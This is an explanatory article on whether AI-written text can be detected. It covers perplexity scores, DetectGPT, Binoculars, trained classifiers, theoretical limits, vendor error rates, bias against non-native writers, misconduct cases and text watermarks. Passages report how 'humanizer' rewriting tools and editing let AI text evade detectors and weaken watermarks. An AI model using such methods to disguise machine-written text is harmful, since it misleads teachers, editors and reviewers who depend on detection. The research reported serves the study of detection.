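# Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?

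## How detectors score a text and what limits them

AI-text detection means working out whether a language model or a person wrote a text. Teachers face this problem with essays, editors with submissions, and social media companies with accounts that may be bots. Research on it began before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made it a problem for nearly everyone who reads other people's writing for a living.

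There are two ways to try to identify AI-generated text. A detector uses only the text and looks for traces that a model leaves unintentionally. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's provider plants in the word choices during generation, and someone with the right secret number, called the key, can check for it later. Detectors are appealing mainly because they don't need anyone's cooperation, while watermarks need the provider's.

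Both routes rely on how a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random, usually from the likelier ones. Entropy measures how uncertain that draw is. It is near zero after "The capital of France is", where only one token fits, and high after "She opened the door and saw", where many do.

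Perplexity measures how surprising a finished text is to a model. To compute it, one runs the model over the text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually occurs, and averages the negative logarithms over all L tokens:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model. Models mostly pick likely tokens, so their output tends to have lower perplexity than human prose. Most statistical detectors use refinements of this idea.

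A detector flags a text as AI-written if its score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. A teacher can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from these rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of checked texts that are AI-written.

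If a detector with a 90% detection rate checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it correctly flags 90. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so one flag in eleven is wrong. With a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 45 human essays, so one flag in three is wrong.

A larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when fewer essays are AI-written. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and AI-written essays. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% if half are. He adds that a label such as "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-like, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text.

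Base rates also vary over time and between sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The estimated share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a flag from the same detector is more likely to be correct on a site with few links to it than on a heavily linked one.

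### How well people judge

The survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022) reports that untrained reviewers did about as well as chance at identifying text by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced an early visual tool to help people detect generated text, using GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year. The tool colours each word in a text by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand, and purple for anything rarer. Machine text comes out almost entirely green and yellow, while human writing has red and purple scattered through it because people choose unlikely words even where an obvious one is available. In the paper's samples, human texts used words outside the top hundred 2.41 times as often as generated ones.

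Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing tried the tool. Each judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The colours probably helped, though a little less than this gain suggests. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-made, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The colours also always came second, so the tutorial and the first round of practice may account for some of the improvement.

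Experience with chatbots matters more than tools in detecting AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust …*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to label news and magazine articles as human or AI-written and explain each verdict. Every human article had an AI counterpart with the same headline. Four of the freelancers seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who frequently used chatbots for writing, caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged 3–4% of the human ones.

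These five then read 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased and some that they had prompted the model to make sound human. Their majority vote missed one AI article and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. They cited clues in vocabulary ("vibrant", "crucial", "testament") and in construction, such as vaguely optimistic endings. They also observed that human reporters keep writing "says", while a model varies it with "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers mistook any fancy word for a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than models, when people make more.

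The result rests on five people and on models from 2024. The researchers found one very good reader among their first five recruits and then hired four more with the same background. Zero false flags in 150 human articles is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. Individual readers were also much less consistent than the group's vote, so the headline number overstates how reliable a single experienced reader is. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three batches, then 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the o1-pro articles prompted to sound human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that tested Anthropic's Claude.

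### Scores computed from a language model

Raw perplexity is a poor detector because it depends heavily on subject matter. A recipe, for example, is predictable whoever writes it. Two well-known methods correct for this by comparing the text's probability with a baseline.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, use slightly altered versions of the text itself. Their idea is that a model's output sits near a local peak of the model's own probability function. Almost any small rewording of it will therefore be less probable to the model. Human text sits on no such peak, so a rewording may raise its probability or lower it. The procedure has three steps, which *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later variant, labels perturb, score and compare:

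1. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and have a second model fill the gaps. Repeat to get, say, 100 altered versions.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every altered version under the model suspected of writing the text.
3. Subtract the average for the altered versions from the value for the original.

In symbols, with x the text and x̃ an altered version,

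d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Because d is a difference of logarithms, it measures how many times more probable the original is than its altered versions. Suppose a passage has a log probability of −300 and its altered versions average −320. The gap is 20, which suggests that the model wrote the passage. If another passage has a log probability of −400 and its altered versions average −401, the gap is only 1, which suggests that a person wrote it. The second passage is less probable overall, perhaps because its subject is unusual, but the subject affects the scores of the original and the altered versions similarly, so it has little effect on the gap. Mitchell and colleagues also divide d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores, which improves detection slightly.

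The DetectGPT paper reports results as AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. On Wikipedia-style passages by the same model, it reached only 0.79. Its main practical drawback is that scoring a text ideally requires probabilities from the model that wrote it, which ChatGPT did not provide.

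Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, do without the source model. They start from what they call the capybara problem. Ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer will have high perplexity for anyone who has not seen the request, since those two words rarely meet. A perplexity detector would take it for human writing. What the detector lacks is an estimate of how surprising any text on this theme would be, and Binoculars gets one from a second, closely related model. At each position in the text, both models predict the next token. The cross-perplexity is the average surprise when one model supplies the prediction and the other scores it:

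log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σ over positions, Σ over tokens v, of p₁(v) × log p₂(v)

The Binoculars score divides the surprise of the actual words by this expected surprise:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The method divides how surprising a text's words are to a model by how surprising a second model's choices would have been in the same spots. Human writers' choices tend to be more surprising than the second model's, which raises the ratio. Human texts average about 1, and the method flags anything below 0.901. In a passage GPT-4 wrote about an astrophysicist capybara, both quantities are high, but their ratio is 0.73, so the method flags it.

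Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detects over 90% of ChatGPT text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Text from later models has been harder for it to detect. In tests on Russell and colleagues' articles, Binoculars at its more lenient threshold detected all 30 written by GPT-4o but only 73% of those written by o1-pro. At its strict threshold, it detected 10% of the o1-pro articles.

The score is also ambiguous, as its inventors acknowledge, because it measures whether a similar model could plausibly have produced the text, not whether one did. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Of the eleven famous texts the inventors tested, three scored in the machine range.

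### Trained classifiers

Other detectors use a trained model instead of a chosen formula. Developers collect many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and usually fine-tune an existing language model to tell them apart. Open Pangram, one of the two detectors in Visokay and colleagues' web study, is a fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. Such classifiers can be very good. Pangram's commercial version roughly matched the expert vote on Russell and colleagues' articles. But the training rewards the use of any feature that separates the two sets of texts, even one unrelated to authorship.

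For *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as punctuation, variation in sentence length and number of paragraphs. They measured performance with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The classifiers scored 95–97 out of 100 when trained and tested on one public collection of essays, news and fiction. The same classifiers scored 67–77 on a second, more varied collection.

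For a classifier trained on the second collection, the most important feature was the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged, while the human texts it correctly cleared had a median of 17. The classifier had largely learned to label text without paragraph breaks as AI-generated, a pattern that came from how the collection was assembled.

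The classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the test sample, or 74%, yet its F1 score was still about 80. The score was high because AI texts outnumbered human ones in the sample and F1 does not count human texts that are correctly identified. F1 can therefore be high even for a detector that nobody could responsibly use on students.

The same weakness also affected how well classifiers caught text from newer models. A classifier trained on the first collection missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. One trained on the second collection missed 3% and 18%, respectively. These classifiers are small, and averaging four of them restored much of the lost accuracy on a third collection, so the failure is not inevitable. Still, a detector's score on its developer's own test data is weak evidence of how it will perform on anyone else's texts. Visokay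 and colleagues found that context affects stronger tools too. Open Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites.

### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

In the GPT-2 years, many researchers were fairly hopeful. Gehrmann and colleagues captioned one pair of examples as easy to tell apart. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported a detection rate of about 95% for its own classifier, but judged this too low for standalone use and expected detection to remain a long-term challenge. Larger models already seemed harder to detect. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) recounts that a simple classifier was 88% accurate on the smallest GPT-2 but 74% accurate on the largest. After ChatGPT, the worry became that accuracy would keep falling as models improved.

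Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, gave that worry a mathematical form. Imagine that human writing and a model's writing are two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. For every possible detector,

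AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Any detector flags some set of texts, and by definition the probabilities that the two distributions assign to that set differ by at most TV. The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 1 if that is smaller. The area under this limit, plotted against the false positive rate, is the bound.

With TV = 0.2, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is poor. With TV = 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, which looks excellent. But the formula follows from the fact that a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. If a school insists on a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches at most 91% of AI texts when TV is 0.9, and at most 21% when TV is 0.2.

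None of this is disputed, but the pessimistic forecast also assumes that better models lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test, since nobody can measure TV over all possible texts. They offer evidence from two experiments. One uses artificial three-token sequences and small neural networks. The other compares four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after reducing the vocabulary to five classes of token. TV fell as model size increased in both, but applying that result to modern chatbots is a large extrapolation.

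Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption because DetectGPT kept working on the largest public models of the time. They also pointed out that developers no longer train models purely to imitate human text. Chatbots are trained further on human ratings of their answers, which may well make their style less like ordinary prose. The theorem also implies a minimum TV for any given AUROC. For example, DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX is possible only if TV between the human and generated articles is at least 0.68. A detector that works well on one kind of text is therefore evidence that the two distributions are still far apart for that kind of text.

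A more direct reply came within weeks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound and note that it concerns a single sample. Given n samples from the same source, what counts is the distance between the distributions of whole collections, and that distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the distance for one sample is above zero. If it is δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε is on the order of

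n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

When δ = 0.1, a detector can reach an AUROC of at most about 0.6 with one sample, and it needs about 230 samples, up to a constant factor, to reach 0.9. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed. In an experiment with passages by GPT-2, a basic word-count classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

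The simple version of the reply assumes that the samples are independent, but sentences in one essay are not. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples, though this requires more of them. All the samples must also come from one source, which fails when a writer drafts some paragraphs and generates others. The argument is convincing for their own example, a social media account with many posts, but a teacher with one 600-word essay cannot get 230 more from the same source.

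So the two results are compatible, as Schnell also concludes, because one limits what a fixed amount of text can reveal and the other describes what more text can add. He objects that both treat human writing as a single distribution. A lawyer, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language plainly do not draw from the same one. Model output also varies with the version, the prompt and later editing. A general-purpose detector has to work even for the group of writers and the model whose text is most alike, and a high score on one pairing is little evidence about untested pairings.

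## How accurate detectors are and whom they wrongly flag

OpenAI released a detector on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July, citing its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, about three in four flagged essays would be human-written.

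Vendors now claim much lower error rates. Turnitin, a company known for its plagiarism checker, says it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Its chief product officer, Chechitelli, writes in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that this rate applies to documents in which the tool finds at least 20% AI writing, and that the rate for single sentences is about 4%. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that Turnitin checked the document rate on 800,000 writing samples from before ChatGPT. If people wrote nearly all of the 38 million submissions from those six weeks, a 1% rate would mean up to 380,000 false flags. Turnitin hides scores below 20% to limit unfounded accusations, and its vice-president of AI acknowledges in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment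 rethink’* that the tool misses some AI text as a result.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that the AI detection companies GPTZero and Pangram also advertise false positive rates below 1%. Independent tests mostly support these claims for unedited text.

### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four AI models wrote a counterpart to each passage. With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3–2.9%. Originality.ai, a third commercial tool, wrongly flagged only 0.1% but missed up to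 37%. Pangram was less accurate on passages under 50 words, where it wrongly flagged about 2% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews.

The one open-source detector in the study, a classifier trained on GPT-2 output, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages. Even after Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, it flagged between 31% and 78%. A classifier from around 2019 is a weak baseline, so this result is weak evidence of how newer public tools perform.

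GPTZero objected that the economists had used the wrong field from its output, an average of sentence scores instead of the verdict on the whole document. It rescored the passages and reported one false flag and a detection rate of 99.3%, just ahead of Pangram's 98.9%. The objection seems fair, but the new numbers reflect more than a change of field. GPTZero used a model from December 2025, months after the benchmark came out, and it trains on texts from the same kinds of source, though it says it doesn't train on this dataset.

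In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran a harder test. It took 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all from before 2022. For each writer, three leading models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Epoch then gave each model a plain request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages.

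| Epoch AI's results | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

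Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human-written passages as AI, and 16 of those were fiction, about a tenth of the human fiction tested. Pangram missed one of 99 AI imitations of fiction but 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "Mixed" verdict, which Epoch counted as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

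Even with zero false flags in 495 passages, the true false-flag rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat more, because each author supplied five passages and those are not independent. The writers were accomplished professionals, so the result may not apply to students. Neither Epoch nor Jabarian and Imas tested Turnitin, the detector involved in most of the misconduct cases below.

The same version of Pangram did much worse on rewritten scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions reduce abstracts from a scientific journal to their key points and then expand those points into new abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest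 model in the study. Pangram had missed none of Epoch's plainly prompted scientific passages. Those passages were longer, came from other models and did not start from a human text, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors to see how well they work on new models. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually caught at least 85% of rewrites by its next one. The exceptions were GPT-5 (27%) and Muse-Glimmer (4%), the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. Detection rates therefore need rechecking whenever an important model comes out. Detectors also change. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in both studies.

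### Writers with English as a second language

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a high one for particular groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on essays by native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors cleared nearly all the native speakers' essays.

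The likely cause is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers their essays' perplexity and makes many detectors more likely to flag them as machine-written. Emi (2025), writing for Pangram in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, accepts this criticism of perplexity-based tools. Pangram's own classifier does not use perplexity. According to Epoch, GPTZero does, so testing GPTZero is the better way to find out whether the bias persists.

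Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The results from the older essays suggest that this gap mostly reflects a real difference in AI use rather than bias in the detector.

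GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate. The study is still good evidence that a current commercial detector need not have the bias that Liang and colleagues found.

Public detectors vary much more. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) had access to 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. On the originals from 2018–2022, the false positive rates of 13 public detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four tools that use raw measures of predictability flagged almost everything, while Binoculars, which compares predictability with a baseline, flagged almost nothing.

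This pattern fits the perplexity explanation, but it is weak evidence of bias. The study had no native writers for comparison, and it applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector, however unsuitable. It also had no AI-written texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have looked perfect. The before-and-after comparison is more informative. Professional editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. If non-native wording were the main trigger everywhere, editing should have lowered both. (One of the three researchers works for the company that did the editing.)

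Turnitin reports no statistically significant bias in its own test on English learners. It also notes that Liang and colleagues did not test its detector, which does not score texts as short as theirs. Turnitin does acknowledge a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false positive rate on submissions under 300 words. The choice of tool clearly matters. A 2026 review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false positive rate across six experiments of 56% for non-native students and 3% for native ones, which is very different from what Isley and colleagues found with GPTZero.

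### Edited and paraphrased text

In general, paraphrasing an AI-written text makes it harder to detect, and polishing a human text with AI makes a flag more likely. Karr and colleagues measured both effects on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–2015. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash "refined" those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers then ran all the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. After that, Pangram and GPTZero flagged about 4% or fewer.

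Not every humanizer works this well. Jabarian and Imas tested StealthGPT and found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer texts, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr and colleagues did not check whether Undetectable AI's rewrites preserved the abstracts' scientific meaning, so some of the abstracts that evaded detection may not have been usable.

They conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their numbers support this only if Gemini's refinement of the abstracts resembles permitted editing. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, required at least some changes, and did not limit them to grammar. Much of the resulting wording may be Gemini's, even though the ideas are not, so it is unclear whether flagging such a text is an error.

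A detector's accuracy depends on what counts as AI-written. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova et al., 2026) distinguishes seven definitions. Under one, a whole document counts as AI-written if the share of its tokens that came from a model reaches some threshold. A 400-word essay with 120 words from a chatbot is 30% AI, so it would count as AI-written at a threshold of 20% but not at 50%. Another definition counts only sentences whose prompts broke the rules, which might allow a writer to ask for a grammar correction but not for an argument. A detector can at best guess at the prompt, because the finished text does not contain it. Dycke and colleagues recorded the full writing history of more than 350 texts by 99 people and found that detectors often did well under only some of the definitions.

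A school that allows grammar help but bans generated arguments can't enforce that rule directly with a detector score. Pangram can separate fully human texts from fully generated ones almost perfectly and still be of little help with essays written with some AI help.

### Detectors in misconduct cases

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. It had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025). The university called those figures substantially overstated. According to RNZ (2025), it said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and had immediately dropped every case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. That share is not a false positive rate, because some referrals did not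 involve AI and a dismissal does not prove that the student wrote the text.

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection as of February 2026, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory*. The University of Melbourne has kept it and calls it only one piece of evidence, but UMSU, its student union, describes accused students panicking and facing long delays. Some conferences rely on detectors more heavily. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. If Pangram wrongly flags whole papers as rarely as it did abstracts, it probably flagged at most one paper written entirely by people. This estimate doesn't cover papers whose authors wrote a draft themselves and had a model polish it.

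Treating a detector's score as one piece of evidence helps only if the university also weighs the other evidence. In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history paper that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. Newby, who has learning disabilities, said he had worked on it with tutors, one of them from the university's support programme. Two other detectors classified the paper as human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer ruled against him, and the same officer denied his appeal.

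Newby sued under a New York law that let him challenge the decision as "arbitrary and capricious", according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. On 28 January 2026 the judge ordered Adelphi to clear his record, calling its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", Newsday reports. She faulted the officer for ignoring the other two detectors' results and for deciding the appeal against the original ruling. Both faults concern how Adelphi handled the evidence, not Turnitin's accuracy. The other two detectors' results were only modest evidence in Newby's favour, since detectors can miss a lot of AI text.

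*AI and academic misconduct*, from the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a complaint in which a student argued that the university's software had already flagged an earlier essay that everyone later agreed was not AI-written. If a detector wrongly flags someone's writing because of its style, it may do so again, so the same few people can be falsely flagged repeatedly. A second flag on the same student is then much weaker confirmation than it appears.

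### Estimates across many texts

Known error rates are more useful for estimating how common AI writing is. Flags come from AI-written texts that the detector catches and from human-written texts that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

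Estimating what share of web pages are AI-generated requires knowing roughly how many of a detector's flags are wrong, but not which ones. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 2,000 of 10,000 pages. The estimated share of AI-generated pages is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%, slightly more than the 20% flagged. If it flags only 300 pages, the estimate is about 1.3%, less than half the 3% flagged.

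Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction to reach their 24% estimate for web pages. They estimated the false positive rate from flags on pages from before 2022, which contained almost no AI text, and let it vary with language, text length and type of site. They estimated the detection rate from four collections of labelled texts. With 5.1 million pages in the sample, the margin of error was under one percentage point.

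That margin depends on the labelled texts resembling what is now on the web. Researchers can use old pages to measure the false positive rate, but not how often a detector catches text from models released later. In the example above, if newer models had cut the detection rate to 50%, the same 2,000 flags would imply that 37.5% of the texts were AI-generated.

Isley and colleagues found that 56% of college applicants in the 2025 cycle had submitted at least one admissions essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, and they think this is probably an underestimate. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false positives should add little to the figure, and counting any AI-written essays it missed would raise it.

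## How text watermarks work and how much editing they survive

A text watermark is a pattern of word choices that the provider chooses in advance, so unlike a detector, it doesn't depend on a model's writing habits. The provider can also calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. However, changing the words weakens the pattern.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that is easy to follow by hand. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

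1. It combines the key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores to probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's probability relative to a red one's by about 7.4. If many tokens are equally likely and half of them are green, the model picks a green one 88% of the time. If a single red token had a probability of 99%, the model still picks it about 96% of the time. The boost therefore has the most effect when several tokens are plausible. A cruder version bans red tokens altogether, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

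To check a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and the text itself. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. It counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. If T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens. A text with 130 has z ≈ 4.2. If editing cuts the count to 112, z falls to about 1.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The edited text would go undetected even with a 1% false positive rate, where the threshold is 117 green tokens.

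Their test used roughly 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. The average passage had about 160 green tokens, and 98.4% of the passages exceeded the threshold. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced memorized human text.

This false positive rate, unlike that of detectors, doesn't depend on how simple or predictable the writing is, because the key assigns the colours at random. A student writing in a second language is no more likely to use green tokens than anyone else. The main exception is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name fifty times contains fifty green tokens from the name alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fix this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

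### Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities

The green-list method makes some tokens more likely than they are under the model's original probabilities, which could lower quality. A distortion-free watermark leaves the probability of each next token unchanged when averaged over keys. It changes only the source of the randomness used to pick each token.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the first such scheme while working at OpenAI in autumn 2022. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random. If the model gives a token probability p, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

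r^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 and "mild" 0.3, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.8. Then "warm" scores 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 and "mild" scores 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48, so the software writes "mild". Over many keys, "warm" still wins exactly 70% of the time, but the winners tend to have high r values. So the detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − r) and adds up the scores, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta. The average score per token is 1 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

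When Anthropic announced a watermark for its model Claude in 2026, the technology blogger John Gruber doubted that a detectable signal could leave the quality of the prose intact. Aaronson replies in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the model was already choosing at random among a vast number of about equally good texts, so there was never one "original" text for the watermark to damage. His reply is right for distortion-free schemes, but Gruber's objection has some force against the green list.

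Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer every time. Anyone who noticed the lack of variety could infer that there was a watermark.

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stricter standard in 2023. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even if it can send the model many prompts of any kind. Distortion-free sampling of single tokens doesn't guarantee this, because patterns can still appear across many answers. Their method starts each answer with ordinary random draws. Once this opening contains enough entropy, the method uses it and the key to determine the later draws. Two answers will almost never share such an opening, so the same pattern almost never recurs.

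Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks text from Gemini, uses a tournament instead. In a version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same token may appear several times. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. Candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher number advances, and a random draw settles ties. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

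*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) presents the method and reports a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, although such ratings are too coarse to reveal small changes in style.

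### Text that leaves little choice

All these methods need entropy. Under Aaronson's rule, a token that was certain to appear has an average score of 1, the same as in unmarked text. A choice between two equally likely tokens raises the average to 1.5, and a choice among ten raises it to about 2.9. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes.

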